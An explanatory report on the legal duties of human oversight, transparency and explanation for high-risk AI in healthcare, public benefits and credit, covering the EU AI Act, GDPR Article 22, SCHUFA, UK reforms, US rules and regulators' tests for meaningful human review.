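# Human oversight, transparency and explanation duties for high-risk AI in healthcare, public administration and finance

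## What the duties are and what they are for

Many laws now require organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in serious decisions about people to let a person check and overrule the system, to disclose how it works, and to give reasons for its output. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes such duties for "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those in certain listed uses and product types. These systems face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. The Act overlaps with older laws on data protection and consumer credit, some of which date from the 1970s.

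The duties concern people who have to decide what to do with a judgement that a computer has made about somebody else. These people usually did not build the system and cannot see much of how it works. A radiologist may open a mammogram on which software has already circled two suspicious areas. A caseworker in a benefits office may have to decide whether to stop a payment after a fraud model has flagged the claim. A loan officer may read an application with a credit score beside it that is slightly below the bank's usual cut-off.

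### Who owes what to whom

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Article 3 defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional use. So a firm that sells its own mammography software is a provider, and a hospital that uses the software is a deployer. A bank that develops its own scoring model can be both, because building a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service.

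The reviewer is the radiologist, caseworker or loan officer whom the deployer assigns to check the system's outputs. The affected person is the patient, claimant or applicant whom the decision is about, and they may not know that a system was involved.

Transparency, explanation and oversight differ in who receives them. Transparency is disclosure about the system as a whole: that it is in use, what it does, how well it works and where it fails. Under the AI Act, providers must give much of this information to deployers. *Article 13*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. For example, a hospital learns from the vendor which kinds of scan the software handles badly.

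An explanation is narrower and covers why the system gave one particular output. The loan officer needs it to judge whether to rely on the score, and the applicant needs it to understand the refusal and perhaps dispute it. Article 86, also in the European Commission's edition, gives some affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer owes this explanation, so a refused applicant would ask the bank, not the software firm. The right applies only to certain listed uses, and only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and no other EU law already grants the same right.

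Human oversight consists of the arrangements by which people monitor a system in use and can disregard, overrule or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that oversight has to be deliberate. An organisation must give named people the job, train them for it and fit the role into its structure, rather than rely on whoever happens to sit between the software and the customer.

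### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight often use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that it can mean a worker who labels training examples, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They classify the person's role by what happens if she does nothing. She is in the loop if no decision can come out without her, and on the loop if the decision goes out anyway and she can only stop or change it.

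On an older scale of automation levels, the computer acts at level five if a human approves, and at level six unless a human vetoes in time. Although the two levels are adjacent on the scale, an absent reviewer blocks every decision at level five and lets every decision through at level six.

A radiologist who has to sign each report is in the loop. A loan officer is on the loop if the bank's software refuses small loans automatically while she monitors a queue and can reverse refusals. What she can change depends on when she sees the refusals. If she sees them before they take effect, even in a daily batch, she can still reverse the decision for an individual applicant. If she reads last week's logs, she can only change how the system treats later applicants. She could also set limits in advance, such as a ban on automatic refusals above a certain sum, which constrain every decision without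 her reviewing any. Baum and Laux call these three modes synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory.

A person can be in the loop without giving the decision much thought. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as in-the-loop however routine it has become, so they consider separately whether the person forms her judgement independently of the machine or through it. A radiologist who looks only at the areas the machine has circled has the same place in the chain as one who studies the whole image and weighs the patient's history, but she contributes far less judgement of her own.

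Data protection law gives people special rights over solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. A formal signature is not enough. Even if a person acts at the end of the process, an earlier step can count as an automated decision. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision.

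Lawyers widely read the data protection rule as requiring a human in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that the AI Act's oversight requirement instead calls for someone who can correct a process from outside it. One person can end up with both jobs, but Gaube and colleagues separate them in an example about software that flags possible bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who uses the flags to reach a diagnosis is carrying out the task. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and safety officers who watch for a decline in the software's performance. If a hospital has not filled those oversight posts, the first radiologist has to check her own reading. Baum and Laux regard this as a problem that the system's designers have to solve.

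### Errors by the system and by the reviewer

A false positive is a false alarm, as when a fraud model flags an honest claimant. A false negative is a miss, as when mammography software leaves a tumour unmarked. A reviewer's position in the process determines which of these errors she can correct. A caseworker who receives only flagged claims can clear honest people, but she never sees the fraudulent claims the model missed.

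Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a loan officer might refuse an applicant because of a low score, even though payslips in the file show a steady income that the score missed. Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission edition) mentions the bias by name and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of a tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that mention.

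Experts are subject to this bias too. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the experiment in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From this it draws a conclusion relevant to all three cases, that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

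### Three purposes

Lawmakers and advocates have defended these duties on three grounds, which often get mixed together.

The most obvious purpose is to catch errors. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore a backstop for a system that should already be sound. Gaube and colleagues accordingly judge it by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They say a person can achieve this by taking over when the system fails or by spotting and overriding bad outputs. The most demanding standard is that the person and system together do better than either alone. They also warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases, so adding a person can make decisions worse.

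Another purpose is to let people contest decisions. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who get no insight into a decision about credit, insurance or a job cannot challenge it when it is unfair or mistaken. The quality of the reasons also matters. In *Fischl v. GMAC*, an American case whose ruling Justia publishes, a finance company sent a refused applicant a letter saying that his "credit references are insufficient". He argued that the real grounds were his short credit history and the size of the loan compared with his existing debts. An applicant could act on those grounds, for example by borrowing less, but the phrase in the letter gave him little to answer.

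Another purpose is accountability, meaning that some person or institution should answer for the outcome. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) quotes French parliamentarians who feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer" in 1977, though they conceded that human decisions are fallible too. The EDPS also warns that organisations should not use a human reviewer to deflect accountability for what their system does.

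A safeguard can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A precise refusal letter helps an applicant object, but a wrong decision will stand if he doesn't. A senior radiologist's audit may catch a missed tumour but leave the patient without an explanation of how the diagnosis was made.

Human oversight is at its worst when reviewers are responsible for preventing errors but catch none. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that benefit recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many approved them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. In Poland, employment advisers had the power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads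 and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Gaube and colleagues call this general pattern an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

A reviewer with real power may use it to serve someone other than the affected person. The EDPS reports on experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer's accountability to the bank may do little for the applicant.

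### Where the duties came from

The duty to give reasons began in American credit law and at first had little to do with computers. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. The US Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants the right to learn why. The provision survives in the U.S. Code (2020), which requires a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the refusal, whether it was based on a loan officer's judgment or a model's score.

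In Europe, these duties began with limits on automated decisions. In the 1970s, a news report revealed that the French government planned to link its records on citizens through a single identifier, in a project called SAFARI. The scandal led to a data protection law, passed by parliament in December 1977, that provided for both human involvement and explanation. Djeffal recounts that the government's draft would have banned fully automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and that parliament extended the ban to private organisations. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) bars administrative and private decisions that judge a person's behaviour from resting solely on automated profiling. Court decisions of this kind could not rely on such profiling even in part. The next article gave everyone the right to know and contest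 the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

Few countries copied France until the EU did so in its Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 15 gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as creditworthiness or performance at work. A companion article gave them a right to know the logic involved. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) quotes the European Commission's reasoning at the drafting stage that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to computer output because it looks so objective, and so abdicate responsibility. The Commission was describing automation bias without using the term. Bygrave also saw that the word "solely" could make the rule ineffective in practice. He read the rule as covering decisions that a person formally makes but that nobody has actively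 assessed, which anticipates the later test of meaningful involvement. He also noted that, as a side effect, the right to know the logic would require organisations to understand and document it themselves first.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 replaced the directive and kept the rule in Article 22. Djeffal argues that organisations have to design the whole decision-making system around the rights and interests of the people subject to its decisions, and that a checklist is therefore not enough to comply with Article 22.

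These laws leave a gap for the radiologist, the caseworker and the loan officer, who each make the final decision. A rule about solely automated decisions applies to them only if they have no meaningful part in the decision or if, as in *SCHUFA*, a court finds that the real decision was made earlier. The AI Act of 2024 instead attaches its duties to the system, and its oversight requirement expressly covers systems that only give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker.

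Those requirements have not taken effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act so that the requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, European reviewers and affected people must rely largely on the GDPR and the law of each sector.

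## Working out which duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, while the GDPR's rule on automated decisions depends on how an organisation uses the output. A system can fall under both laws, one of them or neither, so an organisation has to check each separately. The AI Act is the better place to start, because a provider can determine whether a system is high-risk before anyone uses it. The organisation can then examine the decision that the system feeds into to see whether the GDPR's rule applies. Organisations with American patients, claimants or customers also have to check federal sector rules and state laws, since Congress has passed no general statute on automated decisions.

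### Is the system high-risk under the AI Act?

The Act covers only software that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), some automated decision-making systems fall outside that definition. A program that only applies rules its designers wrote, such as one that stops a payment when recorded income passes a limit, may fall outside the Act even if it harms many people, but it can still raise the GDPR question.

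An AI system is high-risk if it qualifies either through EU product-safety law, the usual route for medical devices, or through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas. Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on the purpose the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and sales material. A provider whose marketing promotes high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by excluding those uses in its terms of service.

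Four entries on the list matter most for healthcare, public administration and finance. The entry on public benefits covers systems that authorities, or firms acting for them, use to judge eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits and services, including healthcare. The European Commission reads this entry broadly. A model that flags sickness-benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a case handler then takes over, because the flag influences who faces delay, suspension or refusal. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is also high-risk, but software that only suggests which office should handle an application is not.

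The credit entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or produce their credit scores, but only for some kinds of credit. Scoring people for a mortgage, an ordinary consumer loan, a tenancy or a phone contract is high-risk. Scoring them for a holiday loan, a premium credit card or share trading on margin is not, and neither is scoring a company. Setting an interest rate is not high-risk either, unless the same system also assesses creditworthiness. A scoring system can be high-risk even if a different firm makes the lending decision, so an agency that sells scores to banks is running a high-risk system.

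The insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The Commission includes private long-term care cover and some personal pensions, but car and home insurance are excluded, as is claims handling. Software that checks whether a health policy covers a patient's treatment therefore falls outside this entry, although a refusal may hurt the patient far more than a higher premium would. A public authority's system for the same job could still be covered by the benefits entry.

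The emergency entry covers systems that sort emergency calls, dispatch ambulances, police and firefighters, or triage patients in emergency departments. A system that detects signs of a life-threatening condition during a call and alerts the call-taker is high-risk, while one that only transcribes a call on a bad line is not.

The credit entry expressly excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, but the benefits and insurance entries do not. The Commission cites a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, to argue that fraud tools should not generally be high-risk, yet it lists the benefit-fraud flag as high-risk. A provider could cite the same recital to argue that its benefit-fraud tool is not high-risk. The Commission's classification of the flag still looks stronger, because lawmakers wrote the exception into the credit entry and left it out of the other two.

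Medical devices usually take the product route, which has two conditions. The system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must also, as the European Commission reads the rule, undergo an outside conformity assessment or equivalent scrutiny before sale. Software that analyses scans is normally a medical device itself, and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation puts most diagnostic software in classes that need an outside assessment. An emergency triage system that meets both conditions also takes this route, while one that is not a medical device falls under the Annex III entry.

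The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed this route after the draft guidelines came out. It narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude functions that only assist users, optimise performance or make a service more efficient. That should matter little to makers of scan readers, which are products in themselves rather than components. The change more relevant to them is that the Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements where a sector's own law protects people equally well. Some products may therefore have fewer duties by the time those duties start to apply.

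### The exemption, and why a reviewer does not trigger it

A system on the Annex III list can avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The European Commission interprets all four exemptions narrowly. Translating a benefits application qualifies, but labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the case does not, because the label is a judgement about the evidence. A recommendation on the individual case also does not count as preparation.

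A provider cannot split a system into modules that look harmless on their own and exempt each one. If the modules' combined output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as a single system.

Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring and fraud models evaluate people in this way, so they do not qualify. The exemption is mostly useful for tools that handle documents.

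The Commission gives software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision as an example of an exempt system, because the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. That reasoning is open to some doubt, since a busy case handler might read only the summary. An omission in it could then decide the claim, and the system would have none of the high-risk safeguards.

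Adding a human reviewer does not by itself remove a system's high-risk status. Under the draft, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a reviewer at the end of the process does not change. The degree of human involvement can help show that a task is preparatory, but a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, summarises the position as no human-in-the-loop exemption. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight removed high-risk status, complying with that requirement would make it stop applying.

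Providers classify their own systems. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, where a hospital or bank can look it up before buying. A market surveillance authority can reject the classification and penalise a provider that used it to avoid the rules.

Data Protection Report explains that a deployer that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can legally become the provider. A benefits office that sets up an ordinary chatbot to assess claims could therefore be required to produce technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment for a model it did not build.

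All of this rests on draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that classifies a system differently should keep its reasons on file.

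### When the high-risk duties start

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of one year.

Missing technical standards were a main reason for the delay. Providers that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026, and were still developing the rest.

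The European Commission's draft guidelines describe systems already in use as exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, but the guidelines are inconsistent about the cut-off date. The chapter on credit refers to systems in use before the high-risk rules apply, while the general chapter still gives the original date of 2 August 2026. An organisation that bought a system after that date should check the amended Article 111 before relying on the exemption. For systems meant for public authorities, the general chapter sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A benefits office could therefore run an old fraud model for years before the Act's oversight duties apply to it.

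### Is the decision solely automated and significant?

The GDPR already applies, and Article 22 covers any decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. To use health data or other sensitive categories of data for such a decision, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

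Having a human reviewer can change the answer to this question, but not to the first one. If the reviewer's involvement is meaningful, Article 22 no longer applies. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, and also to overstate what the reviewer does.

The Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the figure to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and an outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

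The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had observed that a poor score leads to refusal in almost every case. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the lender generally would not have that information. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

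The Court left national courts to decide on the facts whether a bank relies "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off clearly does, but one whose officers regularly lend to people with poor scores has a better argument that it treats the score only as evidence. The bank's records of how often its decisions depart from the score would help to settle the question.

The Dutch data protection authority has since applied Article 22 on a much larger scale. In August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their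 Uber income while suspended. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which reached the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, reports that only a fine on Meta has been larger. The authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has since appealed. According to the European Data Protection Board, Uber has stopped the violations and no court has given a final ruling.

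The Uber case is useful for benefits offices and banks because the Dutch regulator treated a temporary suspension as significant when it cut off someone's income. The case offers less guidance on weak human review. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes deactivations with no human review, so the regulator did not have to decide how much review would have been enough.

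Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed an omnibus on data law, separate from the one on AI. The proposal would recast the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company rely on the contract condition even where a person could have taken the decision. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position is a basis for negotiation with the Parliament, so organisations still have to follow the present text of Article 22 and *SCHUFA*.

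### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D, which Parliament had passed in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles allow, subject to safeguards, what Article 22 had prohibited with some exceptions.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling shaped the decision. Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. For most other data, an organisation may automate a significant decision if it follows the safeguards in Article 22C, which require it to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts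 as meaningful involvement or a significant effect.

A British lender can use software to refuse loans without first showing that automation is necessary for the contract. Most of the applicant's protections apply after the decision, and many depend on the applicant requesting them.

The AI Act does not apply to a purely British deployment, but a British provider that sells its system in the EU must comply, because the Act covers providers wherever they are established (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

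### Which American rules apply?

American law mostly sets duties by sector. Credit law includes a duty to give reasons, and medical software, public benefits and insurance each have their own rules. Some states have added rules that apply across sectors.

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in serious decisions. It covered fields including lending, healthcare, insurance and essential government services, and let people appeal against adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave lawmakers another session to revise the law. Summaries of the 2024 text may therefore be out of date, and an organisation with customers in Colorado should check the current statute for both the duties and the start date.

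California regulates automated decisions through privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules require a notice before use, access to information about how the system works and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. They cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. California is closer to the GDPR than to the AI Act in making duties depend on how much a human is involved in the decision.

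The Californian rules also cover less than that list of fields suggests. They apply to businesses, so they do not cover a public benefits office. The underlying privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial and medical privacy laws already protect, which excludes many decisions by banks and hospitals.

### Three systems, from start to finish

The first example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device that needs outside assessment, so it is high-risk and the AI Act's duties start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 does not apply while a radiologist examines the whole image and makes the diagnosis. It could apply if the hospital let the software clear normal-looking scans on its own, since a missed cancer is clearly significant for the patient. Because the system uses health data, the hospital would then need the patient's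 explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. In Britain, Article 22B would impose similar limits. In the United States, the rules for medical devices and clinical care matter more than the general state laws.

A benefit-fraud model is high-risk under Annex III if it meets the Act's definition of AI, and the exemption does not apply if the model profiles claimants. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for a new model, and the longer transition applies to one already in use. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, if a flag stops the payment automatically, the decision looks solely automated even if a caseworker checks it a week later, much as Uber's temporary suspensions did. National law might authorise this, but only with safeguards.

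The office has a better case if the caseworker investigates before anything happens to the payment. A claimant could still cite *SCHUFA* and argue that caseworkers rely so heavily on the flag that it is the real decision. The analogy is imperfect because SCHUFA sold its score to a separate company, which created the gap that worried the Court, whereas a benefits office that runs its own model can be asked to explain both steps. In America, the office's duties would come from the rules of the benefit programme and constitutional guarantees of fair procedure.

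The credit score is high-risk when it concerns an individual's access to ordinary credit, and the high-risk duties for new systems also apply from 2 December 2027. If lenders draw strongly on the score, the agency that calculates it is already taking automated decisions under Article 22, even though a loan officer signs the refusal. The agency may also struggle to find an exception, because it usually has no contract with the applicant and would need explicit consent or authority in law. A bank can argue that automated scoring is necessary for its contract with the applicant. The analysis is simpler for a bank that calculates its own score, because it is both the scorer and the lender. In the United States, the duty to give reasons applies whether the bank or an agency calculates the score.

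## Setting up a review that counts as human oversight

An organisation subject to these duties has to turn them into a job that someone can do. Article 14 of the AI Act governs how the provider prepares a high-risk system for oversight, and Article 26 governs whom the deployer puts in charge of it. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 without changing its wording, as the European Commission's consolidated edition shows. Until the high-risk duties start, the reviewer matters mainly under data protection law, and regulators have published several tests for whether a reviewer's involvement is real.

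### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

The provider must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight has to address foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The provider of a fraud-detection model therefore has to consider that some offices will treat a flag as proof of fraud.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a benefits system might build in an on-screen warning that a claimant's records are incomplete, and instruct the benefits office to speak to the claimant before stopping a payment. A buyer should therefore find out before signing how much of the oversight its own staff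 will have to do.

Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system, as delivered, must enable reviewers to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies (a caseworker may need to know that a fraud model handles irregular earnings badly);
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output;
- interpret the output correctly (a risk score of 80 may be a ranking, and not an 80% chance of fraud);
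- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider has to enable these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the controls can differ between systems. Halting a system safely can require more than switching it off. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses a smart insulin pump as a running example in its guide to Article 14. A pump that stopped delivering insulin could endanger the patient, so its makers would have to plan what happens after it stops.

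Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital can't meet this duty by naming whoever is on shift, regardless of their qualifications. The deployer is otherwise free to organise its own staff, and the article doesn't set a number of reviewers or of cases per day.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system compares someone's face or other physical traits with a database to find out who they are. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a false match would do the most harm.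 The rule does not cover a bank that only checks whether a customer is who she claims to be.

The EDPS describes two ways of using a second reviewer. In a sequential check, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. In a parallel check, both decide without knowing the other's answer, so the first judgement can't influence the second. The word "separately" in Article 14 fits the parallel check better, though the article does not expressly require that the first answer be hidden from the second person. A benefits office could use a parallel check for its most serious decisions, although the law does not require it to.

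### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise Article 14 for requiring only awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk of bias directly. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address bias caused by the design of the system and the context in which people use it.

Read as a whole, Article 14 of the EU AI Act can apply to bad design, although its clause on automation bias is weak by itself. A provider could try to satisfy that clause with a paragraph in the manual, and a caseworker who had read it might still face a long queue and a screen that made every flag look certain. But the duty to design for effective oversight also covers the interface, and reviewers must be able to interpret outputs and override them. A provider whose screen steered reviewers towards acceptance would struggle to show that they could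 oversee the system effectively, whatever its manual said.

The point about context is harder to answer because a software firm does not set a benefits office's performance targets, and Article 26 does not mention time per case. Neither article defines "effective" or sets a minimum catch rate (the share of the system's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects). If a reviewer has far too many cases but also has an override button and a training certificate, an authority could find it difficult to prove a breach.

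Technical standards could supply some of the missing detail, and Laux and Ruschemeier want them to refer to research on automation bias. The draft standard on human oversight that AESIA points to, prEN 18229-1, was among those still unfinished in October 2026.

### Four tests of a real review

The most concrete test comes from the UK's data protection regulator, until recently the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, a reviewer should:

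- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain solely automated. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

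The British test depends largely on when a person takes part. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes "human involvement", which happens while the organisation is making the decision, from "human intervention", a review that someone can request after a solely automated decision. A bank that raises credit limits automatically and looks at a case only when a customer complains provides human intervention but not human involvement. The bank owes its customers this review as a safeguard, but the original decision is still solely automated.

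The ICO sets a rather low standard in one of its examples of meaningful involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. If she looks only at the clocking-in data, she will not learn whether the machine was faulty or the employee had permission to start late.

The Dutch test would catch that problem. The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published the final guidance on 23 July 2025. The final version requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This goes further than the British wording, which refers to the factors on which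 the decision was based. A caseworker who only rechecks the model's inputs might meet the ICO's criterion, but the Dutch test would also require her to look at the payslip the model never received.

The EDPS sets the most demanding test because it judges oversight by its results. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. A diligent reviewer with full authority could pass the British test and fail this one if her overrides made decisions worse on balance. The EDPS also suggests that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume the system is operating autonomously and organise oversight accordingly.

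AESIA focuses more on the organisation around the reviewer. It recommends an interface that non-technical staff can use, a governance structure with managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and training that ends with an assessment. In its example of a system that grants social aid, the responsible officials see how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families receive similar results. This would help them notice patterns of errors that they couldn't see in any single file.

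An organisation can pass one of these tests without passing the others, because the tests serve different laws. The British and Dutch texts help determine whether a decision is solely automated, while the Spanish guide concerns Article 14 of the AI Act. Reviewing a sample of a bank's automated credit refusals could be a sensible part of oversight under the Act, and the EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, with reservations. But the bank would still be making solely automated decisions about the applicants outside the sample.

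The texts also differ in status. The Dutch guidance is final. The EDPS's paper is finished but expressly offers no legal interpretation. The Spanish guide is not binding, and its December 2025 revision predates the Digital Omnibus, which AESIA said it would account for in an update.

The British guidance is still a draft. The ICO's *Technology* page lists the final version for "Winter 2026", and the previous version stays available until then. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, its online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The phrase "meaningful human involvement" is already law, so British organisations must apply it now, though the criteria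 may change.

### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) identifies four necessary conditions for effective oversight, and the EDPS bases its recommendations on them. The system must give the reviewer a means to intervene and override. She must have access to the information she needs to evaluate its output. She must have agency, so that she can depart from the output when appropriate. And she must have "fitting intentions", meaning that she wants to reduce the risks to the people affected.

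Each condition is necessary, so strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. A loan officer may have an override button and a full file but no agency, because her manager questions every departure from the score. Another may have complete freedom but use it to protect the bank's margin. The employer is also partly responsible for reviewers' intentions, since targets and cost pressure shape what they try to achieve.

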